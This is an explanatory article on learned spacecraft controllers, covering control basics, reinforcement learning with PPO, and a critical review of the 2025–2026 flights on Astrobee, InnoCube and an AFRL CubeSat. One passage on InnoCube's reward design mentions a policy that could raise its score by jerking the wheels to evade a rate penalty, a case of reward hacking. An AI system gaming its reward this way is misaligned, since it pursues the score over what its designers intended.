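# Learning-based control of operational spacecraft and the engineering rigour expected of it

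## How spacecraft are controlled and what a learned controller changes

In learning-based spacecraft control, a trained rule, usually a neural network, makes some of the decisions about how a spacecraft moves, in place of a rule written by an engineer. Researchers had studied this in simulation for years before it reached orbit in 2025, when an American team used it to steer a free-flying robot inside the International Space Station and a German team used it to turn a small satellite. A spacecraft can cost hundreds of millions of dollars and almost nobody can go and repair one, so engineers expect to know beforehand how each part behaves when it breaks. How well they can know this about a trained network depends on what the network does on board, which is easiest to see by looking at the controller it replaces.

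### One control cycle

A spacecraft's attitude is its orientation, and attitude control means turning the craft to a chosen orientation and holding it there. According to *Onboard Systems*, a chapter of NASA's online introduction to space flight, an interplanetary probe's main dish has to point within a fraction of a degree of Earth for the probe to communicate. Solar panels have to face the Sun, and an engine burn has to push the craft in the right direction.

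An onboard computer does this work in a loop. At fixed intervals it reads the sensors, estimates the current state, calculates a command and sends it to the actuators. *LeLaR* (Djebko, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop that runs once per second on InnoCube, the 4.2-kilogram satellite that the German team used.

No sensor is good enough alone. A star camera compares its picture of the sky with a star catalogue and is accurate to an arcminute or better. But Starin and Eterno warn in their textbook chapter, *Attitude Determination and Control Systems*, that the Sun can blind it and that the most accurate star cameras stop working when the craft turns too fast. Gyroscopes measure rotation without an outside reference, but their readings drift. Software therefore combines the two, often with a Kalman filter, which weights each measurement by its expected error. The result, called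 the state estimate, gives the best available figures for attitude and rotation rate. The controller works only from this estimate, so a wrong estimate produces a wrong command even when the controller is perfect.

The commands go to actuators, which on many spacecraft are three reaction wheels mounted at right angles to one another. When a motor spins one wheel faster, the body of the spacecraft turns the other way, because the total angular momentum stays the same. Each of InnoCube's wheels can exert at most 2 millinewton-metres of torque. The wheels also have a maximum speed. Sunlight, the Earth's magnetic field and uneven gravity exert torques on the spacecraft, which the wheels counter by spinning faster, and eventually thrusters or electromagnets have to remove the excess momentum.

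Alongside this loop, the spacecraft runs functions for fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR). They detect abnormal readings, identify the faulty unit and respond, for instance by switching to a spare. NASA's *Onboard Systems* gives the example of a timer that restarts whenever a command arrives from Earth. If it runs down to zero, perhaps after a week, the software treats the receiver as failed and switches to redundant hardware. A more drastic response is safe mode, a minimal state that maintains power, temperature and communication until operators can intervene. Safe mode usually still needs some attitude control, so designers keep that control simple and robust. Starin and Eterno's example uses coarse Sun sensors, which are small solar cells that draw no power and almost never fail. The Magellan probe to Venus kept its last-resort instructions in one kilobyte of read-only memory,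 where a runaway program could not overwrite them.

### The law an engineer writes

Between the estimate and the wheels sits the controller, and on most spacecraft it is remarkably short. A proportional-derivative (PD) law for one axis reads:

torque = −k_p × attitude error − k_d × rotation rate

The first term acts like a spring that pulls the spacecraft towards its target, and the second acts like friction that slows it down before it swings past. The engineer picks the two gains, k_p and k_d.

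InnoCube's ordinary controller is a law of this kind. For small errors, its published gains act like a spring of about 0.002 newton-metres per radian and friction of about 0.015 newton-metres for each radian per second. If the satellite is at rest 10 degrees off target, the law commands about 0.35 millinewton-metres, a sixth of what the wheel can deliver, and the satellite begins to turn back, gaining roughly half a degree per second every second. As the error shrinks, the spring term weakens until the friction term exceeds it and the wheel starts to slow the turn.

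The law is attractive because engineers can use it to predict much of the spacecraft's behaviour on paper. In the equation of motion, it makes the spacecraft a damped oscillator, a standard textbook system that is stable for any positive gains in the idealised case. The natural frequency is √(k_p/I), where I is the moment of inertia, the body's resistance to being turned. For InnoCube that gives one swing in about half a minute, which is slow compared with a control loop that runs every second. The damping ratio, k_d/(2√(k_p × I)), is about 0.8, which means an overshoot of one or two per cent. A steady disturbance leaves an error equal to the disturbance divided by k_p, so 0.01 millinewton-metres would hold the satellite about 0.3 degrees off target. If the true inertia is 15 per cent higher than the engineer assumed, the damping ratio falls to 0.75 and the behaviour changes little.

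On real spacecraft, wheels reach their limits, long solar panels bend, fuel sloshes, and a controller that responds too fast can amplify the vibration it is meant to suppress. Starin and Eterno use linear theory mainly for preliminary design, keep a margin for the effects it leaves out, and check the complete system in simulation. Designing a controller so that it can be analysed also limits its performance. Chapin, Stewart and colleagues (2025) point out in *Autonomous Planning In-space Assembly Reinforcement-learning free-flYer (APIARY)*, the American team's account of its experiment, that a large spacecraft controlled in this way may need tens of minutes or even hours for a single turn.

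### The same loop with a network in it

A learned controller replaces that one line. On Astrobee, the cube-shaped robot on the space station, Chapin and colleagues replaced the calculation of force and torque with a neural network and left the rest of the software unchanged. InnoCube's network takes 39 numbers, including the attitude error, rotation rates, wheel speeds and magnetic field, and returns three wheel torques. It has three hidden layers of 64 units each. Those sizes imply about 11,000 fitted parameters, compared with a handful of gains in the PD law. The satellite's small processor evaluates the network in 38 milliseconds, which is fast enough. But no single parameter corresponds to stiffness or damping, and the formulas for overshoot and steady-state error no longer apply.

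Reinforcement learning, the method behind both flights, finds the numbers by trial and error. It has four elements. The state is the information used to choose an action, which for Astrobee was the errors in position and orientation and the linear and angular velocities. The action is the command, here a force and a torque. The reward is a score given after each step, and Astrobee's rose when the robot moved closer to its goal and fell when it moved fast. The policy is the rule that chooses an action from the state. Training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected sum of rewards, usually with later rewards counting for less. In the main training runs for InnoCube, a reward's weight fell by 5% for each second of delay, so a reward 14 seconds away counted about half as much as an immediate one.

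Designers specify the behaviour they want through the reward, which needs careful design. Djebko and colleagues gave the largest rewards for pointing within about one degree of the target and deducted points for drifting away. When operators asked for slower turns, the team penalised rotation rates above 10 degrees per second. It also penalised abrupt changes of command, to stop the policy from getting around the rate penalty by jerking the wheels between extremes. Machine-learning researchers use the term reward hacking for cases where a policy raises its score through behaviour nobody wanted.

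Both teams trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a variant of it. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) describes a cycle of two steps. First, the current policy runs in the simulator and the computer records what happens. During training, the policy gives a probability for each possible action rather than a single fixed choice, so similar situations lead to slightly different commands. A second network estimates how much reward normally follows from each state. An action's advantage, A, is the reward that followed it minus this estimate. The second step changes the policy to make actions with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. The cycle then repeats with fresh data.

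The trouble is that one batch of data can mislead, and a large change made on the strength of it can wreck a policy that was working. PPO therefore looks at the ratio r between an action's probability under the new policy and under the old one, and maximises the average of

min( r × A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A )

where "clip" holds r inside the stated range and ε is typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20 per cent likelier, making it likelier still earns nothing more in that round. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with this clipping and −0.39 with no limit at all, the second figure dragged down by one task that went very badly. Clipping restrains the steps of training. It puts no bound on what the finished policy may command in flight.

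The last round of training for InnoCube's controller ran for a billion steps, equivalent to about 32 years of flight at one command per second. An unfinished policy can also quickly set a satellite spinning, so training happens in a simulator, which never matches the real spacecraft exactly. The usual remedy is domain randomisation, in which the software varies the simulated spacecraft from one training run to the next so that the policy learns to handle a range of spacecraft that, ideally, includes the real one. Djebko and colleagues varied the moment of inertia by up to 15 per cent on each axis, although their own estimates had moved by at most 2.5 per cent, and added sensor noise somewhat worse than they had measured in a vacuum chamber. They also note that neural networks tend to do well between the cases they trained on and badly beyond them, so domain randomisation helps only if the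 designers vary the right properties.

After training, a team can freeze the network or let it keep learning. Both 2025 controllers flew frozen, with weights set by training on the ground. A frozen network can still respond differently to different conditions. InnoCube's network receives two successive states and the last wheel command, from which it can in effect gauge how the satellite reacts. Papers often call such behaviour adaptive, but the weights stay fixed, so the controller that flies is the one engineers tested. A network that keeps learning in orbit could follow a spacecraft as it ages, but it will have changed since engineers tested it. Lu, Geng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 203 papers in *Reinforcement Learning for Spacecraft and Space-Mission Autonomy* and found that only some designs update anything during operation.

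### Four levels of control authority

A network can help control a spacecraft without commanding its reaction wheels directly. Lu and colleagues sort the designs in their review by control authority, meaning the commands or mission decisions that a policy can change. Their cases fall broadly into the lower three rows of the table. Advice to people, which gives a learned component the least authority, appears above them.

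| The learned component may | What it hands over | What stands between it and the actuators |
|---|---|---|
| Advise people | A forecast, warning or recommendation | An operator who can ignore it |
| Adjust or guide a conventional controller | New gains, a correction to the torque, or a path to follow | The conventional controller and its limits |
| Choose tasks or targets | The next thing to observe, or a decision to recharge | Conventional planning checks and control |
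| Command actuators directly | Wheel torques or thrust | Whatever limits and monitors the surrounding software imposes |

Hovell and colleagues' policy, from the review, belongs in the second row because it supplies a velocity and a conventional controller achieves it. Stephenson and colleagues' policy belongs in the third because it decides when a satellite takes pictures and when it charges its batteries. InnoCube and Astrobee are in the fourth.

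The rows are not ordered by danger. A scheduler that never commands the wheels can still drain the batteries, while a network that commands them directly can do only limited harm if other software caps their speed. Good results in the second row should be credited to the combination of learned and conventional control. Lu and colleagues report that when Yan and colleagues removed parts of a hybrid controller for a spacecraft that has captured a target, they found that most of the response came from the conventional part.

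### Why replace a law that works

The reason advocates stress most for using a learned controller is uncertainty about the spacecraft itself. Djebko and colleagues call classical controllers sensitive to errors in the model, and a policy trained on many variants should be less so. In comparisons that Lu and colleagues collected across a range of inertias, a PPO policy did only slightly better than a conventional law with one fixed tuning and about as well as a law retuned for each case. That is useful if nobody will be able to retune the controller, but it does not make the network the better controller, and most of the evidence in the field still comes from simulation.

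Another argument for learned controllers is that they can need less computation on board. Some conventional methods solve an optimisation problem at every step, which is difficult on the slow processors that spacecraft carry, whereas a trained network only has to be evaluated. Training the network still takes computation, but this is done on the ground. When Tafanidis and colleagues compared learned policies with an optimiser for holding an orbital position, the policies ran faster. The optimiser succeeded less often, but used less fuel in the trials where it did succeed.

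Conventional and learned controllers both require human labour. Engineers tuned InnoCube's PD gains by hand, and Chapin and colleagues say that a skilled operator takes hours to days to prepare and verify one operation of a robotic servicing spacecraft, compared with minutes to hours to develop and deploy a learned behaviour. This comparison slightly overstates the network's advantage, because the conventional figure includes verification, while the team leaves verifiable safety guarantees for its network to future research. Reward functions also need tuning, since someone has to decide how much weight to give smooth commands relative to accurate ones.

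The last reason is distance. Radio signals take too long to cross the solar system for anyone on Earth to catch a fault as it happens, and even InnoCube, in low orbit, is in contact with its ground station for at most about 12 minutes per pass. These delays are a good reason to make decisions on board, but they favour a learned policy only where nobody can write a good enough onboard rule. A PD law also runs on board, and NASA's Deep Space 1 probe planned its own turns with a conventional onboard scheduler and carried them out with standard linear control.

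## Learned controllers that have steered spacecraft

At least three trained networks have steered a craft in orbit since May 2025. One flew a robot inside the International Space Station, one turned the satellite InnoCube, and one sent pointing commands to another small satellite. Two American companies, Shield AI and Sedaro, announced a further flight of autonomous software in August 2026, but it is doubtful that the software included a learned controller. The strength of the evidence from these flights depends mostly on how much the network commanded and what the team compared it with.

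An earlier European project, HOPAS (Hybrid Online Policy Adaptation Strategy), attempted something similar on OPS-SAT, a small experimental satellite of the European Space Agency. The designers meant its network to add a correction to the output of a conventional controller, which would have stayed in the loop. In a full control loop, the network's commands move the satellite and the resulting motion returns to the network as input. According to Djebko and colleagues, HOPAS closed this loop only in simulation and ground tests, never in orbit.

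### Seven minutes with Astrobee

The network in the US Naval Research Laboratory's APIARY experiment controlled more than the network on either of the later flights did, because it governed the Astrobee robot's position as well as its orientation. It sent force and torque commands to Astrobee's existing software, which divided them among the electric fans that propel the robot.

Stewart, Chapin and colleagues (2025), in *Crossing the Sim2Real Gap Between Simulation and Ground Testing to Space Deployment*, describe how the team trained it. The network has two hidden layers of 64 units and had to take up less than a megabyte of memory on the robot's control computer. Training used PPO on 10,000 simulated Astrobees at once. Besides the penalty for speed, the robot earned one reward for position and one for orientation, each of the form

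reward = scale × (1 − tanh(error / tolerance))

where tanh is a function that climbs from 0 and levels off at 1. The tolerance matched the one that Astrobee's own software uses to decide whether the robot has arrived: 10 centimetres in position and 20 degrees in orientation. A robot exactly on target earns the full amount. At the edge of the tolerance it earns about 24 per cent, and half a metre away less than a ten-thousandth.

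Such a reward gives a distant robot almost no information about which way to push, which may be why one of the team's policies learned so little. That policy faced the full range of goals from the start of training and later reached fewer than 10 per cent of the goals in a test. The policy that flew was trained with a curriculum. It began with a single fixed goal, half a metre away in the same orientation, then worked up through 22 levels. The goals moved farther away, the required turns grew, and the simulated robot's mass varied more, eventually by up to 1.5 kilograms above or below 9.1 kilograms. A simulated robot moved up a level once it had kept its reward above a threshold for 1,000 steps, or 16 seconds. Trained this way, the policy reached 92 per cent of the test goals. Missing 8 per cent is still a lot for a spacecraft controller, given that the test used the same simulator as the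 training and allowed errors of 10 centimetres and 20 degrees.

The team varied the mass because it did not know whether the robot on the station would be carrying a payload. In NASA's Astrobee simulator, Stewart and colleagues had the standard controller and each policy back the robot out of its dock, first at normal mass and then with about 2 and 7 kilograms removed. The standard controller's path changed least, although it began to oscillate at the lightest mass. The flown policy's path changed only slightly more. In ground tests, the same policy undocked the robot with and without its arm attached. The curriculum clearly made the policy tolerant of mass changes, though the standard controller it replaced already tolerated them.

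NASA requires a ground check of any new Astrobee software, and Chapin and colleagues did theirs on a two-metre granite table at NASA's Ames Research Center. The robot floats on a film of air above the table, so it can slide and turn but cannot rise or tilt. When commanded to move 30 centimetres, it completed the move within tolerance but drifted sideways and rotated on the way, as it had in simulation. In a simulated undocking aboard the station, the policy overshot slightly and ended noticeably rotated, while the standard controller did neither.

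On 27 May 2025 the team had about seven minutes with the Astrobee named Bumble and flew eight manoeuvres. The robot backed out of its dock, turned 20 degrees one way and 20 degrees back, moved half a metre, and then twice approached the dock and tried to enter it. Both papers illustrate the flight with the undocking, in which the robot stopped short of the half-metre mark but within the permitted 10 centimetres. The comparison curve in Chapin and colleagues' paper comes from an idealised simulation of the standard controller, because the team did not fly that controller through the same manoeuvre. The simulation leaves out draughts and sensor errors, so the comparison somewhat favours the standard controller. But the ground tests also favoured it, and Chapin and colleagues conclude that their policy did not perform as well.

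The wide tolerances also make the successes easy to overrate. If Astrobee had not moved when commanded to turn 20 degrees, it would have finished 20 degrees off, which is the limit of what its software counts as arrival.

The first docking attempt failed. Software on the robot detected that the position error had exceeded a set limit and returned control to the standard controller, which held the robot in place. Chapin and colleagues could not determine the cause, but they suspect that the station's movement caused an error in the robot's estimate of its own position. If so, a conventional controller using the same estimate might also have missed the dock. An operator started the second attempt, which succeeded while the robot was out of contact with the ground.

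*Reinforcement Learning is Making a Buzz in Space* (Winget, 2025), the laboratory's own news article, omits the failure. It reports that the algorithms "performed flawlessly on their first attempt" in a five-minute window, which does not match the team's paper. The article's account of a three-month schedule is more useful, and supports the case that learned behaviours are quick to develop. But Astrobee and its software already existed, the researchers had trained other robots with the same tools, and another research group shared its test time on the station.

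APIARY showed that a network trained only in simulation can fly a real robot in weightlessness, using the computing power left over from the robot's other software. The team did not test in orbit whether the policy tolerates a change in mass, and recovery from a failed thruster remains future work. Stewart and colleagues believe their other simulation results would have held up on the station if there had been time to test them.

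### InnoCube within one degree

The LeLaR project at the University of Würzburg flew a network that controlled the InnoCube satellite's orientation, but not its position, using three reaction wheels. The wheels are hard to control precisely below about 350 revolutions per minute, so the original design included a second network, which did not fly, for the satellite's magnetorquers, electromagnets that push against the Earth's magnetic field. The wheel network would turn the satellite while the magnetorquer network slowly brought the wheels back to about 500 revolutions per minute.

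Training the wheel and magnetorquer networks together was difficult. A bad wheel command can set the satellite spinning within seconds, while magnetorquers are so weak that one wheel command can undo hundreds of magnetorquer commands. The training algorithm therefore could not reliably match rewards to the magnetorquer commands that had earned them. Djebko and colleagues modified PPO to hold each magnetorquer command for several steps while adding up the rewards, which made the command's effect easier to detect. They trained the wheel network first, froze it while training the magnetorquer network, and finally trained both in turn.

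The team did not use this half of the work in orbit, because managing the wheels' momentum takes more than 2,000 seconds and the first tests had to fit into a single ground-station pass. They flew the wheel network alone and found that it did well enough. The magnetorquers only cancelled part of the satellite's own magnetism, which did not involve a network.

The original training strongly rewarded pointing within one degree. A perfectly still satellite could earn up to 11 points per step inside that zone and at most 1 outside it. The team also used one degree as the criterion for success in orbit, counting a turn as settled from the moment the error on each axis drops below one degree, provided it stays there for at least 15 seconds.

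On 30 October 2025 the network turned InnoCube for the first time. The spacecraft started about 149 degrees from its target, rotating at nearly 3 degrees per second, and settled in 114 seconds. For the remaining four and a half minutes of the recording, every axis stayed within 0.66 degrees of the target. The network did this even though operators had capped the wheel torque at about 15 per cent of what it could use in training.

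The team then trained the network further in a simulator that included the operators' new limits, and called the result the flight agent. In December 2025 the team ran the flight agent and the satellite's default PD law through the same two lists of turns. One list started from whatever attitude the satellite had and repeated one 120-degree turn six times, at two-minute intervals. The other contained six different turns.

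| Test | Controller | Turns that settled within 1° | Settling times | Threshold at which every turn settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated turn | Flight agent | 7 of 7 | 44–96 s | 1° |
| Repeated turn | PD law | 3 of 7 | 66–74 s | 1.8° |
| Varied turns | Flight agent | 6 of 6 | 52–124 s | 1° |
| Varied turns | PD law | 2 of 6 | 78–134 s | 2.0° |

Once it had settled, the flight agent stayed within 0.91 degrees of its target on every axis. It was not obviously faster than the PD law on the turns that both completed. The repeated turn took 36 to 38 seconds in the simulator but up to 96 seconds in orbit, partly because the real wheels sometimes failed to respond. The agent also sent more aggressive commands to the wheels than the PD law did and moved the satellite less smoothly. Djebko and colleagues consider this harmless for these manoeuvres and would correct it, if necessary, with a stronger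 penalty in the reward.

The PD law, which settled five turns to the network's thirteen, was a weak baseline. The satellite's original mission needed the antennas to face away from Earth to within 90 degrees and a reflector to face a ground station to within 17 degrees. An engineer had tuned the PD law by hand for those requirements, with no particular emphasis on performance, and the team flew it unchanged. Djebko and colleagues therefore call the results a reference rather than a direct performance comparison.

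The published numbers suggest a simple reason for most of the PD law's failures. When it missed the one-degree mark, the trouble was mainly in roll, the rotation about the satellite's long axis. InnoCube is much easier to turn about that axis, so the designers scaled the roll gain down to about a fifth of the others. In the notation of the PD law, that leaves a spring of roughly 0.0004 newton-metres per radian. The smallest wheel torque in the team's simulation, after a cross-check with the real satellite, is 0.015 millinewton-metres. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the roll error at which the law first asks for that much torque:

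0.000015 / 0.0004 ≈ 0.04 radians, or about 2 degrees

If the wheels do not respond to commands below their minimum torque, the PD law can leave the satellite at rest up to about 2 degrees from its target in roll and about 0.4 degrees in each of the other two axes. This fits the flight data well. The PD law's average errors exceeded one degree only in roll, and it needed thresholds of 1.8 and 2.0 degrees for every turn to settle. The network had trained in a simulator with a minimum wheel torque, so it could have learned to give commands large enough to have an effect. To get one-degree pointing, an engineer could try a higher roll gain or add a term that builds up while an error persists. Until such a controller flies on InnoCube, the comparison shows only that the network beat a PD law that nobody had designed for this task.

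The other limit is that the team tracked the satellite's attitude with gyroscopes alone. InnoCube has no star camera, and its magnetometer and Sun sensors together were not accurate enough for the experiment. Before most turns, the operators defined the satellite's current attitude as a chosen starting value, and the software added up the measured rotation from there. An error of "less than one degree" is thus the difference between the target and this running total.

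An orientation estimate made by adding up gyroscope readings drifts as their errors accumulate. When the team tested the gyroscopes in a vacuum chamber across the temperatures expected in orbit, the error averaged over one minute had a standard deviation of about 0.08 degrees per second on the worst axis and less than 0.02 on the other two. An uncorrected error of 0.08 degrees per second grows to almost 5 degrees in a minute, and neither the controller nor the telemetry would show it. Calibration in orbit should have removed part of this error, but Djebko and colleagues acknowledge that some remains and is hard to determine without an external reference. The comparison between the two controllers is still informative because both used the same kind of estimate, but these data can't establish how accurately InnoCube pointed relative to the sky.

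LeLaR has the strongest evidence of the flights so far. Its team ran a conventional controller on the same satellite in the same month, gave both controllers the same lists of turns, and published the telemetry so others can check the figures.

The university claims more for the method than the data support. University of Würzburg's *World Premiere in Space* (2025) contrasts the automated training with manual tuning that can take months or years. LeLaR's funding, about €430,000, began in July 2024, and its controller first turned the satellite 15 months later. Much of that time must have gone into work that a second satellite would not need, but the saving has not yet been demonstrated in a real project. The announcement also quotes a team member on a new class of "intelligent, adaptive and self-learning" control systems, although InnoCube's network did not keep learning in orbit.

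### A satellite told where to point

The Air Force Research Laboratory announced the third flight on 28 July 2026 in a press release, *AFRL demonstrates neural network control of satellite bus in orbit* (2026). According to the release, the laboratory uploaded a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning, to a CubeSat, a small satellite built from standard 10-centimetre units. Within one orbit and without human intervention, the network steered the satellite towards its objective and away from hazardous conditions, while a watchdog and guardrails ran in shadow mode. The release gives no pointing error, no duration beyond the single orbit and no comparison with another controller.

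*A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues, 2026), published in October, presents data from what is almost certainly the same flight. It describes a CubeSat that carried a reinforcement-learning network and a watchdog, and traces the controller to an Air Force Research Laboratory programme. The match is an inference because neither document mentions the other.

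According to the paper, the network chose a series of target attitudes, called waypoints, and the satellite's own attitude control system did the turning. The network did not command the wheels, a more modest role than the press release suggests when it describes AI "directly commanding the critical function of spacecraft orientation". In the table of control authority, this flight belongs in the row for networks that guide a conventional controller, two rows above APIARY and LeLaR.

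The network had to keep a sensor on the satellite pointed in a given direction relative to the orbit, while keeping it at least 45 degrees from the Sun. As the satellite orbits, the Sun moves relative to the target direction and sometimes comes close to it. The network then has to turn the sensor away from the target, ideally no farther than necessary. It was also supposed to manoeuvre efficiently.

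Hobbs and colleagues trained the network on a textbook model of the satellite's motion. Before the flight they ran thousands of simulations with that model, ten tests with the software on the spacecraft's processor, and eight that also included a duplicate of its attitude control board. The processor tests exposed an error in the waypoint calculation and showed that the network was issuing new waypoints before the satellite had settled at the previous one.

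In orbit, the sensor stayed at least 45 degrees from the Sun. About 1,250 seconds into the test, the network turned the sensor more than 30 degrees from the target direction to maintain that separation. This broke one of the two requirements, but it was the right choice because the other, the Sun limit, was the safety constraint. Simulated and measured attitudes mostly agreed to within 5 degrees, with the largest differences occurring as the satellite settled after large turns.

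Hobbs and colleagues produced the simulated curves after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. They explain that nobody could have known these conditions precisely days or weeks ahead. The agreement shows that their simulators describe the satellite well, but it is less impressive than matching a forecast published before the flight.

The paper also lacks a conventional baseline, comparing the flight data only with simulations and laboratory runs of the same network. An engineer could write a plausible rule by hand that aims at the target when it is far enough from the Sun and otherwise aims in the nearest permitted direction, which takes a little geometry to find. The network may use less effort than such a rule or anticipate the Sun's approach better, but the published results do not show whether it does.

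### Shield AI and Sedaro

The flight announced on 24 August 2026 had a wider scope. Hivemind, an "AI pilot" for aircraft made by the defence company Shield AI (2026), ran on a satellite belonging to the company NOVI Space. The satellite led a group of six, but the other five were simulated. Hivemind weighed imaging tasks against battery charge, pointing and spacecraft health. Over 24 hours, the satellite carried out 189 commands that Hivemind had generated and a second program, SAFE, had approved.

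SAFE comes from Sedaro, a simulation company. When it announced an earlier test on a NOVI satellite, Sedaro described SAFE as autonomy software powered by an onboard simulator. Sedaro's chief executive says this predictive model lets operators validate autonomous decisions before the satellite carries them out.

None of this establishes that a learned controller flew. Shield AI's release does not mention neural networks, training or reinforcement learning. It describes the software's work as "multi-objective optimization", which engineers have long done with conventional algorithms. "AI pilot" is a product description that does not explain how the software makes decisions. Hivemind may well have contained trained components, but unless the companies confirm this, the flight should not count as evidence for learned control.

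It is limited evidence even for autonomy in general. The release does not give the number of commands SAFE rejected, so the figure of 189 does not show how good Hivemind's proposals were. In a second experiment, SAFE and Sedaro's onboard simulators raised the satellite's success rate in starting contact through the Iridium communications network by 8 percentage points. The release does not give the starting rate or describe what the satellite was doing differently before.

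*Toward Trusted Onboard AI* (2025) describes an agent that makes decisions of this kind and was certainly learned. It was trained with PPO to pick among high-level operating commands for a CubeSat. In its first training scenario, the agent earned reward according to the share of the time that the satellite stayed operational. The paper describes what the agent would do if it "were given operational authority", which implies that it had none and could only have advised people.

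### Who was first

The naval laboratory and the University of Würzburg both claim a first, and the claims partly conflict. Chapin and colleagues write that theirs was, to their knowledge, the first control of a free-flying robot in space by reinforcement learning. Djebko and colleagues claim the first successful demonstration in orbit of an AI-based attitude controller, and write that such controllers had previously been tested only in simulations and laboratories. They do not cite APIARY, whose network had controlled both the attitude and position of Astrobee on the orbiting space station five months earlier.

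Both claims to be first hold if they are worded narrowly enough. APIARY was earlier, and was the first flight of a free-flying robot under a learned controller, but it took place in a pressurised cabin, where the robot used fans to push against air. LeLaR has the stronger claim for satellites, because InnoCube turned itself in open space with reaction wheels. HOPAS does not affect either claim, because its full control loop ran only on the ground.

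A group at Stanford University has also flown a trained network on Astrobee. The network supplied a first guess to a conventional trajectory optimiser, which then worked out the path and enforced the safety constraints. The network only assisted with planning, so this work does not contradict the naval team's claim about reinforcement learning.

The Air Force Research Laboratory describes its flight as a "pivotal shift" from AI that manages sensors and payloads to AI that commands a spacecraft's orientation, though it does not use the word "first". InnoCube's network had already been commanding reaction wheels directly nine months before the laboratory's announcement. Hobbs and colleagues are more careful and cite InnoCube's flight as an earlier example of low-level control. Shield AI claims only Hivemind's first flight in orbit and the product's highest altitude and longest deployment, none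 of which depends on whether any of the software was learned.

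## How close learned control is to routine use

All three flights of learned controllers were demonstrations, meant to find out whether the controller worked. In operational use, a mission has to depend on the controller for months without an experimenter standing by. As far as the published record shows, no network that steers a spacecraft has yet been used this way.

A mission depends on a component if the mission loses something it needs when the component stops working. The component may have a backup, as reaction wheels often do, but it must do the job by default. On Astrobee and InnoCube, the conventional controller was the default and the network ran only for tests. Routine use must last for months because a team can pick good conditions for a short test. Over a longer period, the eclipses and temperatures change, the wheels wear, engineers update the software, and people who did not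 train the network take over its operation. Experimenters were also closely involved throughout the 2025 tests. InnoCube's operators set a reference attitude before most turns, and an operator had to start Astrobee's second docking attempt.

The definition of routine use awkwardly excludes single critical uses that are hardly less demanding. In 2022 NASA's DART probe steered itself into the asteroid Dimorphos, and for the last few hours the mission depended entirely on its onboard guidance. DART also shows why learned control needs separating from automation in general. Its software followed rules written by engineers, finding the asteroid as a bright patch in the camera's images and calculating how to steer towards it. It made decisions that nobody on Earth could have made in time, but none of this required training. *Exploration on autopilot* (Stahl, 2025), an article for the Planetary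 Society's magazine, however, presents the probe as an example of artificial intelligence and says that it "didn't just follow a set of prewritten rules".

### Five systems near the boundary

Several systems that people call AI already fly on spacecraft or help to run them. The table gives the level of control authority for five of them.

| System | Learned part | Control authority | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
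| Laser targeting on Mars rovers | None | Chooses targets | Operational |
| Driving software on Mars rovers | None | Commands actuators directly | Operational |
| Rover drives planned with a language model | The model that proposes the route | Advises people | Demonstration |
| Dynamic targeting of a satellite's camera | The cloud detector | Chooses targets | Demonstration |
| Collision avoidance on Starlink satellites | None in the published rule | Commands actuators directly | Operational |

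The three systems in operational use run on rules that engineers wrote, while the two with a learned part are demonstrations. Two of the three operational systems move the vehicle without human approval, so high control authority is evidently not what keeps learned control out of routine use.

Curiosity's laser targeting is the easiest to mistake for a learned system. Stahl notes that every NASA Mars rover since Opportunity has been able to select targets for detailed photographs from its own wide-angle images. On Curiosity the same software, AEGIS, also aims a laser that vaporises a speck of rock so that an instrument can measure its composition. AEGIS looks for closed outlines in an image, measures the size, shape and brightness of each candidate, and ranks them by criteria that scientists on Earth have set. The scientists decide when to run it and can choose the next target themselves.

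AEGIS picked the kind of rock the scientists had asked for 93 per cent of the time, according to Brown (2026), *AI actually flying on spacecraft today is a narrow fix*. Aiming blind would have found it about a quarter of the time. When AEGIS picks the wrong kind of rock, the mission loses one measurement, but a controller that missed its target about as often could lose the spacecraft. Astrobee's controller missed about that often in simulation.

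The driving software could do much more harm. It builds a map of the ground from pairs of camera images, calculates the rover's tilt and clearance along many possible paths, and steers along the best of those that pass. Perseverance has covered most of its distance this way. Human drivers on Earth set the destination and mark areas to avoid, and the rover stops if its tilt or other readings exceed a limit. The software's calculations are geometry that engineers can check. The method also has limits, and Stahl points out that the rovers mostly keep to well-lit ground that is easy to cross.

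In December 2025, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which runs the rovers for NASA, used Anthropic's language model Claude to plan two Perseverance drives of roughly 210 and 246 metres. Claude used orbital images and slope data to propose a series of waypoints. Engineers tested the resulting commands on a simulated rover before sending them, and Perseverance's usual driving software handled the driving between waypoints. Claude is the most capable of the five learned components, but it had the least authority because people could reject anything it proposed. If JPL planned every drive this way, Claude would be in operational use, but only to propose routes to engineers on Earth.

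Dynamic targeting comes closer to learned control. JPL first tested it in orbit in July 2025 on CogniSAT-6, a small commercial satellite. The satellite tilts forward to photograph the ground ahead, and a trained image classifier checks the photograph for cloud. About a minute later, when the satellite passes over the same area, it takes a proper picture only if the classifier found clear sky. A short hand-written rule makes that decision, and the conventional attitude control system points the satellite. The operators choose beforehand what the satellite should look for. This is a sensible first use of a trained network because a wrong classification only loses a picture.

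Starlink operates at by far the largest scale. Its operator, SpaceX, told the US Federal Communications Commission that the satellites made nearly 300,000 avoidance manoeuvres in the year to November 2025, about one every two minutes across the fleet. The satellites plan and carry these out without waiting for a person to approve each one, though SpaceX still commands the fleet and has agreed with NASA that Starlink satellites will be the ones to move. The published rule, which needs no training, is that a satellite manoeuvres when the estimated probability of a collision exceeds about 3 in 10 million. SpaceX has not published the software, so trained components may be used elsewhere, for instance in predicting how the upper atmosphere will slow a satellite.

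Researchers have also tried using learning to plan the avoidance manoeuvre. According to the review by Lu and colleagues, Mu and colleagues trained a policy to weigh collision probability against energy use while the number of nearby debris objects varied. In simulation, a policy trained by Han and colleagues was safer and used less fuel than one trained with an older learning algorithm. That comparison does not show how the policy performs against the threshold rule and conventional manoeuvre planning, which an operator would want to know.

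### What 203 papers tested

The same review, which appeared in November 2026, gives the best available measure of how far research on reinforcement learning for spacecraft has progressed. Lu and colleagues searched Google Scholar, the collections of four publishers and professional societies, and conference proceedings for work available up to October 2026. They combined terms for reinforcement learning with terms for vehicles and tasks, then screened titles, abstracts and full texts. A paper qualified if a learned component directly influenced a control action or decision in a space mission, or if the paper examined how to implement or deploy such a component. Preprints could qualify, and multiple versions of one study counted once.

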